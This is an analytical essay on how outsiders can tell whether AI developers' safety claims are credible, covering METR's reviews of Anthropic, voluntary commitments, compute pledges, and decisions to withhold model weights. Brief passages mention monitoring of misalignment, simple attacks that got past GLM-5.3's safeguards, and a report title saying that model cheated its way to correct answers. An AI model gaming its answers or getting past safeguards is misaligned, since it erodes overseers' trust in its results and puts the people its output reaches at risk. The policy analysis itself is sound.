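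The August report's section on misalignment (roughly, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend) rests on a series of linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out.

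The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but for a different reason. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the verdict doesn't necessarily apply to Anthropic's next model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

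The unpublished examples also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. This is the clearest benefit of their extra access, because readers of the public version couldn't have found it. But they were still relying on the company's own account. They could judge whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion, but they couldn't independently check that Anthropic had described its experiments correctly or included every relevant incident.

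Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Such a right normally makes a favourable review less convincing, because readers don't know how many unfavourable ones the company has blocked. This review was quite critical, yet Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't bind Anthropic to do the same next time.

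In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, a month after Amodei had promised this. Anthropic and other companies had also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"), reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Under the terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

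Anyone could see that Anthropic had kept this promise, because METR confirmed that it had the access, but it was less certain how much the public would learn from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, not only the categories it had announced. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

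The reason is plausible, since details of faster research methods would be valuable to competitors. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing facts could give the same reason, and readers can't judge between the two explanations without seeing the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement. Readers were in a better position with METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because METR (2026) could say that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

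One finding from the November work shows what deep access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

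Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, since it was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have reached that view.

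Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

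Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the October terms, which removed the veto but left the arrangement voluntary. The criticism is right about enforcement, since METR can't stop a launch and the only penalty Anthropic would face for ending METR's access is bad publicity. But a reviewer can be useful to outsiders even if it can't restrain the company. METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

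#### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased weights from theft, to report on safety and to research risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure whether the companies had kept these promises.

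The researchers divided the commitments into 30 specific indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it 1 point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

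The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

These are scores for disclosure. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work and kept quiet, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about how they protect their weights, and this was where they scored worst. Eleven of the sixteen got nothing. (The study gives the average both as 17% and as 22.9%. The scores it reports for individual companies fit 17%.)

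Meta was one of the eleven companies, but anyone could download the weights of Llama, its flagship model at the time. The commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it required much less of Meta than of OpenAI. Wang and colleagues similarly complain that the White House asked the same things of companies in very different businesses. High scores can be misleading for the same reason. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that generate them and got the points automatically.

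Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do. Any developer that wants customers will do that, so meeting this indicator isn't evidence that a developer is careful. The indicators that few companies met may be more informative. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US agency test their models.

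Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise had changed anything, because a company might have done the same work without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did after signing and whether they would have done it anyway. Nobody was responsible for checking at the time, and the commitments carried no penalties. Some people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* defended the commitments as a good first step, faster and more flexible than legislation. That may be a fair argument for making them, but a regulator can't treat a signature as evidence that the work was done.

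#### Pledges of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to a new team, Superalignment, that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Although the pledge gave a specific figure, outsiders couldn't verify it because they didn't know how much compute OpenAI had secured and couldn't see how its staff used it.

The wording also made the pledge smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge and then uses 2,000 units over the next four years. It owes the safety team 20 units, or 1% of what it uses, and could deliver most of them in the last year without breaking the pledge.

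The public learned what happened from people inside the company. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and that the team never came close to receiving 20%. Less than one of the four years had passed, so OpenAI could have argued that it still had time to deliver, although the team it had promised to supply no longer existed.

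A better pledge would give an absolute amount of computing for each year and name an outsider who could inspect the records. CSET lists accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres among the ways a company could make its commitments more credible. Developers may resist publishing such figures. Anthropic, for example, says information about computing can be too commercially sensitive to share publicly, and gives this as one reason for showing such information to evaluators instead.

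An auditor with full access to the records would still have to decide which work counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could meet a high target by relabelling work it was going to do anyway.

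## Withholding weights as a signal of caution

A developer can signal caution by holding a model back instead of promising to be careful. It might keep the weights closed, or it might delay its paid product or restrict who can buy it. For a company that sells access to its models, keeping the weights closed protects sales, while delaying or restricting the product gives some up. People often treat these as the same act despite their different effects.

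Withholding weights, like releasing them, is a fully credible signal only if a developer faking the signal would lose more by sending it than it would gain by being believed. Suppose 100 developers sell access to models. Thirty are cautious, meaning that they would give up some profit to avoid harm, and the other 70 don't care about harm. Each has just trained a model that could help attackers. Releasing the weights would cost each developer 12 in lost sales, so all 100 withhold them. Observers who thought a developer had a 0.3 probability of being cautious still think so after seeing it withhold the weights.

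Delaying the paid product can reveal more. Suppose being thought cautious is worth up to 10, and a cautious developer also gets 5 from avoiding the harm. The arithmetic is the same as for weight releases, with the cost of delay in place of c. If a delay costs 12, only cautious developers delay, so observers who see a delay raise the probability that the developer is cautious to 1. If it costs 8, some indifferent developers also delay, and the probability rises to 0.8. If it costs 2, everyone delays and the probability stays at 0.3.

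Publicity can lower this cost, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how capable it is. If a delay loses 12 in sales but the publicity brings in 7, the net cost is 5 and the probability rises only to 0.5.

OpenAI lost no API sales by postponing gpt-oss in July 2025, because the weights were not a paid product, and it may have kept a few sales by waiting. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also object that OpenAI judged the model's safety by its own framework, without external oversight. The extra tests may have been worthwhile, but a developer indifferent to safety could have afforded the same delay.

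### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

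OpenAI called the decision an experiment in publishing AI research responsibly. Supporters thought researchers should practise handling dangerous models before they had any. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and the secrecy was good publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while making its work harder to reproduce. In August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing.

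OpenAI had no paid language model in 2019, so withholding GPT-2's weights neither protected sales nor sacrificed any. It lost some goodwill among researchers and gained a lot of attention shortly before it set up a for-profit arm and raised money from Microsoft. Outsiders can't tell whether withholding the weights left OpenAI better or worse off, so the episode is weak evidence either way. The full release in November counts against the idea that OpenAI simply wanted to keep GPT-2 for itself, but an independent copy was already public by then, so OpenAI gave up little by publishing.

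GPT-3, the next model, had more commercial value. OpenAI kept its weights closed in 2020 and sold access to it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the GPT-2 decision as heralding OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases. This retreat is consistent with caution about increasingly capable models, but also with OpenAI having discovered that it could sell them.

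### GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner compared two other cases in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the CSET brief that applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a long document about the model's risks and what the company had done to reduce them. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until another company had launched a similarly capable product.

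Imbrie and colleagues thought the system card was useful to researchers but less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had rushed to respond. Imbrie and colleagues thought Anthropic, by contrast, had made its commitment more credible by giving up future revenue to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

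The two companies' acts differ in the way the example suggests. Writing a system card takes staff time and gives critics material, but the product still goes on sale, whereas a delay loses sales. Both companies kept their model weights closed throughout.

The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI also delayed a valuable product. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before launch. Some of that work made GPT-4 more useful as well as safer, so the delay is hard to interpret, but the same could be true of Anthropic's work on Claude.

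The size of Anthropic's sacrifice is also uncertain. ChatGPT's success suggests that releasing Claude earlier could have won an enormous audience. But a signal depends on what the sender expected to lose, and in 2022 even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to become so popular. A young company might also have waited because its product wasn't ready or it had too few servers. And because the public didn't know about Claude, the delay couldn't reassure people until Anthropic told them about it.

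Some people doubt that Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude slowed the race. They suspect that OpenAI staff heard about Claude before ChatGPT came out, and that this may even have encouraged them to launch. This is speculation, and it concerns the effect of the delay more than the motive, since Anthropic could have sincerely tried to avoid a race and failed.

Sam Altman had a different objection, which was that Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, had criticised the company and praised its rival while US regulators were investigating OpenAI. Toner answered that she had written an academic analysis for policymakers. Altman's complaint may bear on how a board member should behave, but it doesn't affect the argument about costs.

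A more serious problem is that the delay didn't commit Anthropic to anything later. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, people argued about whether it had broken an understanding that it wouldn't push the frontier forward. Its defenders replied that it had never promised to stay behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that wants to convince a rival that it won't abuse powerful AI. The rival fears what the state will do after it gains a decisive advantage. Similarly, Anthropic's restraint in 2022, when it was small, is limited evidence of what it would do as a market leader.

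### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had more to lose by withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find flaws in software and write working attacks without human help. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it didn't intend to release to the public. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

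Anthropic's restriction on which customers could use the model is evidence of caution, because other companies would have paid for it. At the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by the summer, every 1% of sales lost over two months is about $108 million. Withholding the weights isn't evidence of caution, because Anthropic would have kept them closed in any case.

The real loss could have been much larger or close to zero. Mythos Preview might have attracted many new customers, but a company whose servers are already full loses little by turning customers away. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes the pseudonymous commentator roon, who joked that Anthropic's main problem was having too much demand and needing to get rid of some of it. If that was true, a company indifferent to the risks might also have restricted the model and benefited from the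 publicity.

Critics saw the warning as marketing. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares it with OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. Jack Clark ran the OpenAI policy team that decided to withhold GPT-2 and made the public case for doing so, and Dario Amodei led the research team that built it. Both later co-founded Anthropic. The comparison fairly describes the publicity, but OpenAI had no GPT-2 customers to turn away.

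Security experts took the danger seriously. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, describing a future in which every ransomware gang can find and exploit flaws cheaply. Cisco's security chief also said that AI had crossed a threshold. But Cisco was part of Project Glasswing, so it had some interest in the model's reputation.

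Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser. According to O'Reilly (2026), an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute confirmed that hacking ability of this kind was real and consequential. The evaluation makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity, but it doesn't show how much harm a general release would have caused.

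O'Reilly notes that OpenAI, by contrast, put GPT-5.5 on general sale, and that some people called it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". OpenAI's choice suggests that a seller in Anthropic's position could have sold its model widely, which makes Anthropic's restriction more informative. But OpenAI's release also meant that the restriction protected the public less, because attackers could try GPT-5.5 instead.

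Anthropic soon narrowed its restriction, putting Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June with cybersecurity safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe Mythos 5 as the same model with those safeguards removed, available only to vetted organisations. Ordinary customers could now pay for most of what the model could do, so the restriction cost Anthropic much less revenue. The narrower restriction fits Anthropic's stated reason, since the danger it had described was hacking, but a company that wanted to earn as much as possible without being blamed for an attack might have made the same choice.

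### Anthropic's position on open weights

Anthropic's caution about its own product made its warnings about other companies' weights easier to believe, but the company also had much more to gain from those warnings. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that closed-model companies benefit when governments examine open models more closely. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that this could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public instead protect large companies from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business after it declined to sign the July 2026 industry letter.

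In a July 27 post for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and he thought it didn't matter whether that government published the weights. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thought open-weight models could be riskier in these areas, partly because developers can't easily monitor how people use them.

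He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model. Instead, he wanted tighter controls on chips sold to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

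Amodei's opposition to the ban is slightly stronger evidence than this denial. A ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and he gave its opponents a good argument against it. A company that cared only about sales might have stayed silent. But most of the industry already opposed the ban, so his post probably did little to change the outcome. The post also helped answer an accusation that was damaging Anthropic.

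His three proposals don't clearly distinguish the motives either. Chip controls would slow Chinese competitors, and limits on distillation would protect the value of Claude's outputs. Safety tests would apply to Anthropic too, but a rich company can pay for them more easily than a small one. Amodei would partly address this concern by exempting less capable models, including those from startups and universities. A well-funded open developer near the frontier would still face a harder test than Anthropic, because it would have to show that its model stayed safe after users removed the safeguards.

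The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers. A rule may be good for the public and also profitable for the company that proposes it.

Anthropic's support for stricter rules on itself is better evidence of caution. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts AI safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. The version Anthropic endorsed would have imposed continuing costs on Anthropic's own closed models, so a seller indifferent to safety would have had less reason to back it. Endorsing a bill still costs much less than complying with it, especially if the bill is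 unlikely to pass.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which usually publishes its weights, also held a model back. In August 2026 it said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners would get access during that time. Zhipu also published the model's hacking scores, so its warning served as an advertisement too. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% on a test of turning flaws into attacks, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

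Withholding weights runs against an open developer's strategy, so Zhipu's delay could in principle have been a stronger sign of caution than the same act by Anthropic. But the delay lasted only two weeks, which was too short for Zhipu to give up much. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Zhipu then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete attacks by itself. In simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but didn't work against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it could also help defenders.

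Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest in reporting that a free competitor is dangerous, but outsiders don't have to rely on it for the main finding. Twelve days before Anthropic's report, a US government testing centre had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular also found that the model could complete multi-stage attacks, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests. The comparison with Claude is harder to check, because Anthropic can change its safeguards or block a tester's account.

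It was less clear how much harm would follow. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. He had pointed out that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks then came in October. He largely kept his view that such models speed up an existing problem, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

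Closed models' safeguards can also hinder defenders. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had to use an open model to analyse a hack because its questions triggered closed models' filters. The article also cites research that found no current method of making open models tamper-resistant withstands every attack. If so, a cautious open developer with a model like GLM-5.3 couldn't have made it fully tamper-resistant in two weeks, and would have had to withhold the weights for much longer.

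The GLM-5.3 report is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, since a cautious company and one that feared cheap competition would both have published it. Project Glasswing is better evidence. Anthropic said in April that similar abilities would spread and that defenders needed a head start. Zhipu released a comparable model less than five months later, by which time Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws. A company that only wanted publicity would have had less reason to give defenders so much access.

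### Thinking Machines' staged releases

Thinking Machines, the company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, tries to make withholding temporary. It published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026, and explained its policy two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Under this policy, a model can start with monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. The company then widens access as evidence about the model and society's defences improves, aiming at each step for "the most open option the evidence supports".

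Thinking Machines mainly considered whether releasing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It tested the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects and its ability to use that knowledge, and fine-tuned the model to find out how harmful it could become. Four outside organisations also tested it, including FAR.AI for weapons and hacking risks and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. The company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk.

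| Stated condition | How an outsider could check it | What the check would need |
|---|---|---|
| The weights add no material risk beyond existing open models | Run the same dangerous-capability tests on Inkling and its open competitors | A threshold for "material" |
| The company tests what happens without guardrails | Retrain the published model and compare results | Details of the company's own test |
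| Defenders are ready for wider access | Measure how quickly organisations repair known flaws | An agreed speed that counts as ready |
| Access widens when the evidence supports it | Compare the date of each step with the evidence published by then | A date for reviewing any model still held back |

The comparison with existing open models is the easiest condition to check, because outsiders can download both Inkling and the models it is compared with. Inkling wasn't a frontier model, so the condition was also fairly easy to meet. A stronger successor would be a better test of the policy.

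The policy also suits the company's business. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning through a platform called Tinker, and a free model that people want to customise brings it customers. But if it kept a better model at the hosted fine-tuning stage, customers would have to use the company's servers. So if a model stayed at that stage for a long time, the reason could be caution or a wish to keep the revenue. If the company said in advance which test result would move a model to the next stage, outsiders could see whether the model moved when that result came in.

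### Evidence that would separate caution from commercial interest

A model's danger and commercial value usually rise together, so cases where they diverge are the most useful for judging why a developer withholds weights. An old closed model is one such case, because publishing its weights should add little danger if anyone can already download something more capable. Amodei's description of harmless open models as a public good would seem to favour publishing early versions of Claude, yet Anthropic has kept those closed as well. This shows that danger isn't the only reason Anthropic withholds weights, but it doesn't make Amodei's warnings about stronger models insincere. A company may also want to protect its methods, or may not think it has a duty to provide every public good.

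A developer could also find that a model is dangerous in a way its customers don't care about. Suppose a popular coding model turns out to be unusually good at designing viruses. A company that suspended sales until it had fixed the problem, while competitors kept selling similar models, would give up a lot to prevent a harm that few customers would have noticed. If it only kept the weights closed and went on selling unrestricted access, its stated concern would be much less convincing, though it could still be partly sincere, since monitored access is safer than a download.

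Company records could settle some questions that outsiders now have to guess at. A sales forecast written before the decision would show what the company expected to lose by holding a product back, and server records would show whether it could have served more customers. Safety results from the same weeks would show whether the company knew of the danger before the delay or only later used it as an explanation. An evaluator with access to all three could estimate the cost of the delay without relying on the company's account of its motives.

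## How markets, governments and rivals have read past releases

Investors, governments and competitors usually have to react to a release within days or weeks, long before outsiders see the developer's sales forecasts. They can learn from the release how capable the model is, how cheaply a company can build and run such a model, how many companies now compete to sell one, and what the developer wants. Their reactions give some idea of which of these they paid attention to.

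### Why DeepSeek published R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Six months earlier, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained his thinking about openness in an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. At the time of the interview, the company's funding came from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and few people outside the industry had heard of it.

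Liang said that secrecy protects a technical lead only briefly, and that DeepSeek's real protection was a team that kept learning. He said that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work, and that openness earns a company respect and attracts people to it. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He wanted Chinese companies to contribute basic technology after decades of using other people's, and hoped that others would build products on DeepSeek's models. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved away from openness and asked whether DeepSeek would too, Liang answered that it would "not change to closed source".

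He added that open source and publishing papers "do not cost us anything". If that was true, releasing R1 is weak evidence that he values wide access, because in the worked example every type of developer releases when the cost is low. The remark is fairly credible, since a founder who wanted to look generous would have described the release as a sacrifice.

But releasing R1 probably did cost DeepSeek some profit. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's own February 2025 analysis, which put R1's income at $562,027 on an average day, about 6.5 times its running cost. That was an upper estimate, because it priced free use as if everyone had paid. Still, a company with margins near that size loses real profit when customers use the same model on another host. But DeepSeek had too few chips to serve everyone, so some of those customers would have gone elsewhere even if it had kept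 the weights private.

Commentators disagree about Liang's motives. A commentary from the Australian university UTS (2025), published two weeks after R1, took his relaxed attitude to competitors as a sign that he cared more about curiosity and creation than money. A more commercial explanation is that openness brought DeepSeek recruits and customers. Many Chinese companies and government bodies connected R1 to their own systems in 2025, and ChinaTalk infers that some of them now pay for the API. A political explanation is that DeepSeek's openness serves the Chinese state.

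Liang has acted on his stated preference for openness. According to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*, he reportedly hesitated to accept outside money that could change the company's openness. Turning investors away can be a sacrifice, but High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek, so he could afford to do it. In May 2026 DeepSeek did raise outside money in a 50 billion yuan round, with Liang himself supplying 40% of the total.

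An unofficial transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors leaked that July, though nobody at DeepSeek has confirmed it. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang told them DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, and that this didn't prevent it from making money. This was harder to tell investors than the public, because many investors would presumably have preferred a company that charged for its best work. But he also told them, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, that although DeepSeek can have a lofty mission, it is "at bottom" a company, and that selling API access could support it if research stalled.

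ChinaTalk finds Liang's conviction hard to doubt because he has put so much of his own wealth into DeepSeek. That investment is good evidence that he wants to build artificial general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that he wants everyone to have it, because he would need the same money to build it in secret.

DeepSeek's conduct since R1 is more informative. The company now has outside shareholders, and Liang says in the transcript that it may earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026. Yet DeepSeek has kept releasing its models under the MIT licence, while Moonshot tightened its terms. This is evidence against the view that DeepSeek is simply a model seller. But a founder who mainly wanted recruits, prestige and a strong Chinese technology industry could have done the same without valuing access for its own sake.

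### What share prices responded to

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy compares how share prices moved after R1's release and after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Prices moved several days after R1's release, once people had seen how quickly users were adopting it and outside analysts had written about it, so Taboga measures the change from the close on Friday, January 24, 2025 to the close on Monday, January 27. For K3, he measures from the close on July 15 to the close on July 17.

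| | R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by the same amount both times, but different companies suffered. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about costs. If DeepSeek could train a leading model for a few million dollars, the industry might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Nvidia's fall as the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history.

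The cost figure that alarmed investors had already been public for a month. DeepSeek had published it with V3, and it left out the cost of earlier research. Investors seem to have taken it seriously only after R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science.

Investors who sold because they expected demand for chips to fall were wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper AI apparently led people to use much more of it. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Traffic to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost 40-fold over that period, even though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

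Kimi K3 brought no comparable news about costs. Running all of Artificial Analysis's index tests on it cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Taboga suggests that investors instead saw another credible supplier at existing prices for leading models. This would explain why Zhipu's shares fell furthest, since GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Alibaba and Tencent also publish good open models but earn most of their money elsewhere, and their shares hardly moved.

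Taboga doesn't claim that either release caused these changes. Companies were reporting their earnings during both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Xi Jinping's speech on AI, which Taboga doesn't list, also came on July 17. Such events could have hidden part of a release's effect or exaggerated it, so the falls aren't an upper limit on that effect.

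Taboga also chose the dates partly from market commentary about when prices moved, which makes a large movement more likely to appear in the results. A headline that Taboga cites attributed a $3.3 trillion loss in chip stocks to K3 without accounting for any of these problems.

The share prices are not evidence that investors were judging Moonshot's or DeepSeek's intentions. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, ten days after the measured fall, so investors could only have been reacting to the model and a promise to release the weights. Zhipu's shareholders would also have had reason to worry if Moonshot had planned to keep K3 closed. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a value of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue. Investors willing to pay close to that must have expected that Moonshot could release its weights and still make large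 profits.

### Bond yields around 47 releases

Björkegren looked for a broader reaction in the US bond market. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price. In theory, inflation-adjusted long-term yields should rise if investors become more confident that AI will bring either enormous wealth or catastrophe, because both give people less reason to save. But an earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around the releases of leading models, almost all of them closed.

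Björkegren added more open models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. The simplest comparison is between yields 15 trading days before and after each release. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

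Releases often came so close together that the days after one overlapped with the days before another. To deal with this, Björkegren also used a regression that treats each day's change in yield as a constant trend plus a separate contribution from every release within 15 trading days. A day six days after an open release and two days before a closed one counts towards both estimates. Adding up the daily contributions gives the total movement around each kind of release. The results for 30-year bonds, in basis points, were as follows.

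| | Around closed releases | Around open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government bonds | Down 13 to 18 | Up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | Down 7 to 10 | Up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

The difference on ordinary bonds had a p-value below 0.01. The smaller figures in the second row are more relevant because the theory about wealth and catastrophe concerns returns after inflation. The p-values for the difference in that row range from 0.01 to 0.04.

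Björkegren then checked how robust the result was. The general pattern also appeared in corporate bonds, in the 2023–2024 releases alone, and when the window was 5 or 30 days instead of 15, though the 5-day gap was smaller. Leaving out one or two pairs of releases sometimes made the difference statistically insignificant. Björkegren also shuffled the releases' labels 5,000 times, and the shuffled labels rarely produced such a large gap. The fall around closed releases was more robust than the rise around open ones, which was not clearly distinguishable from the ordinary trend in several tests.

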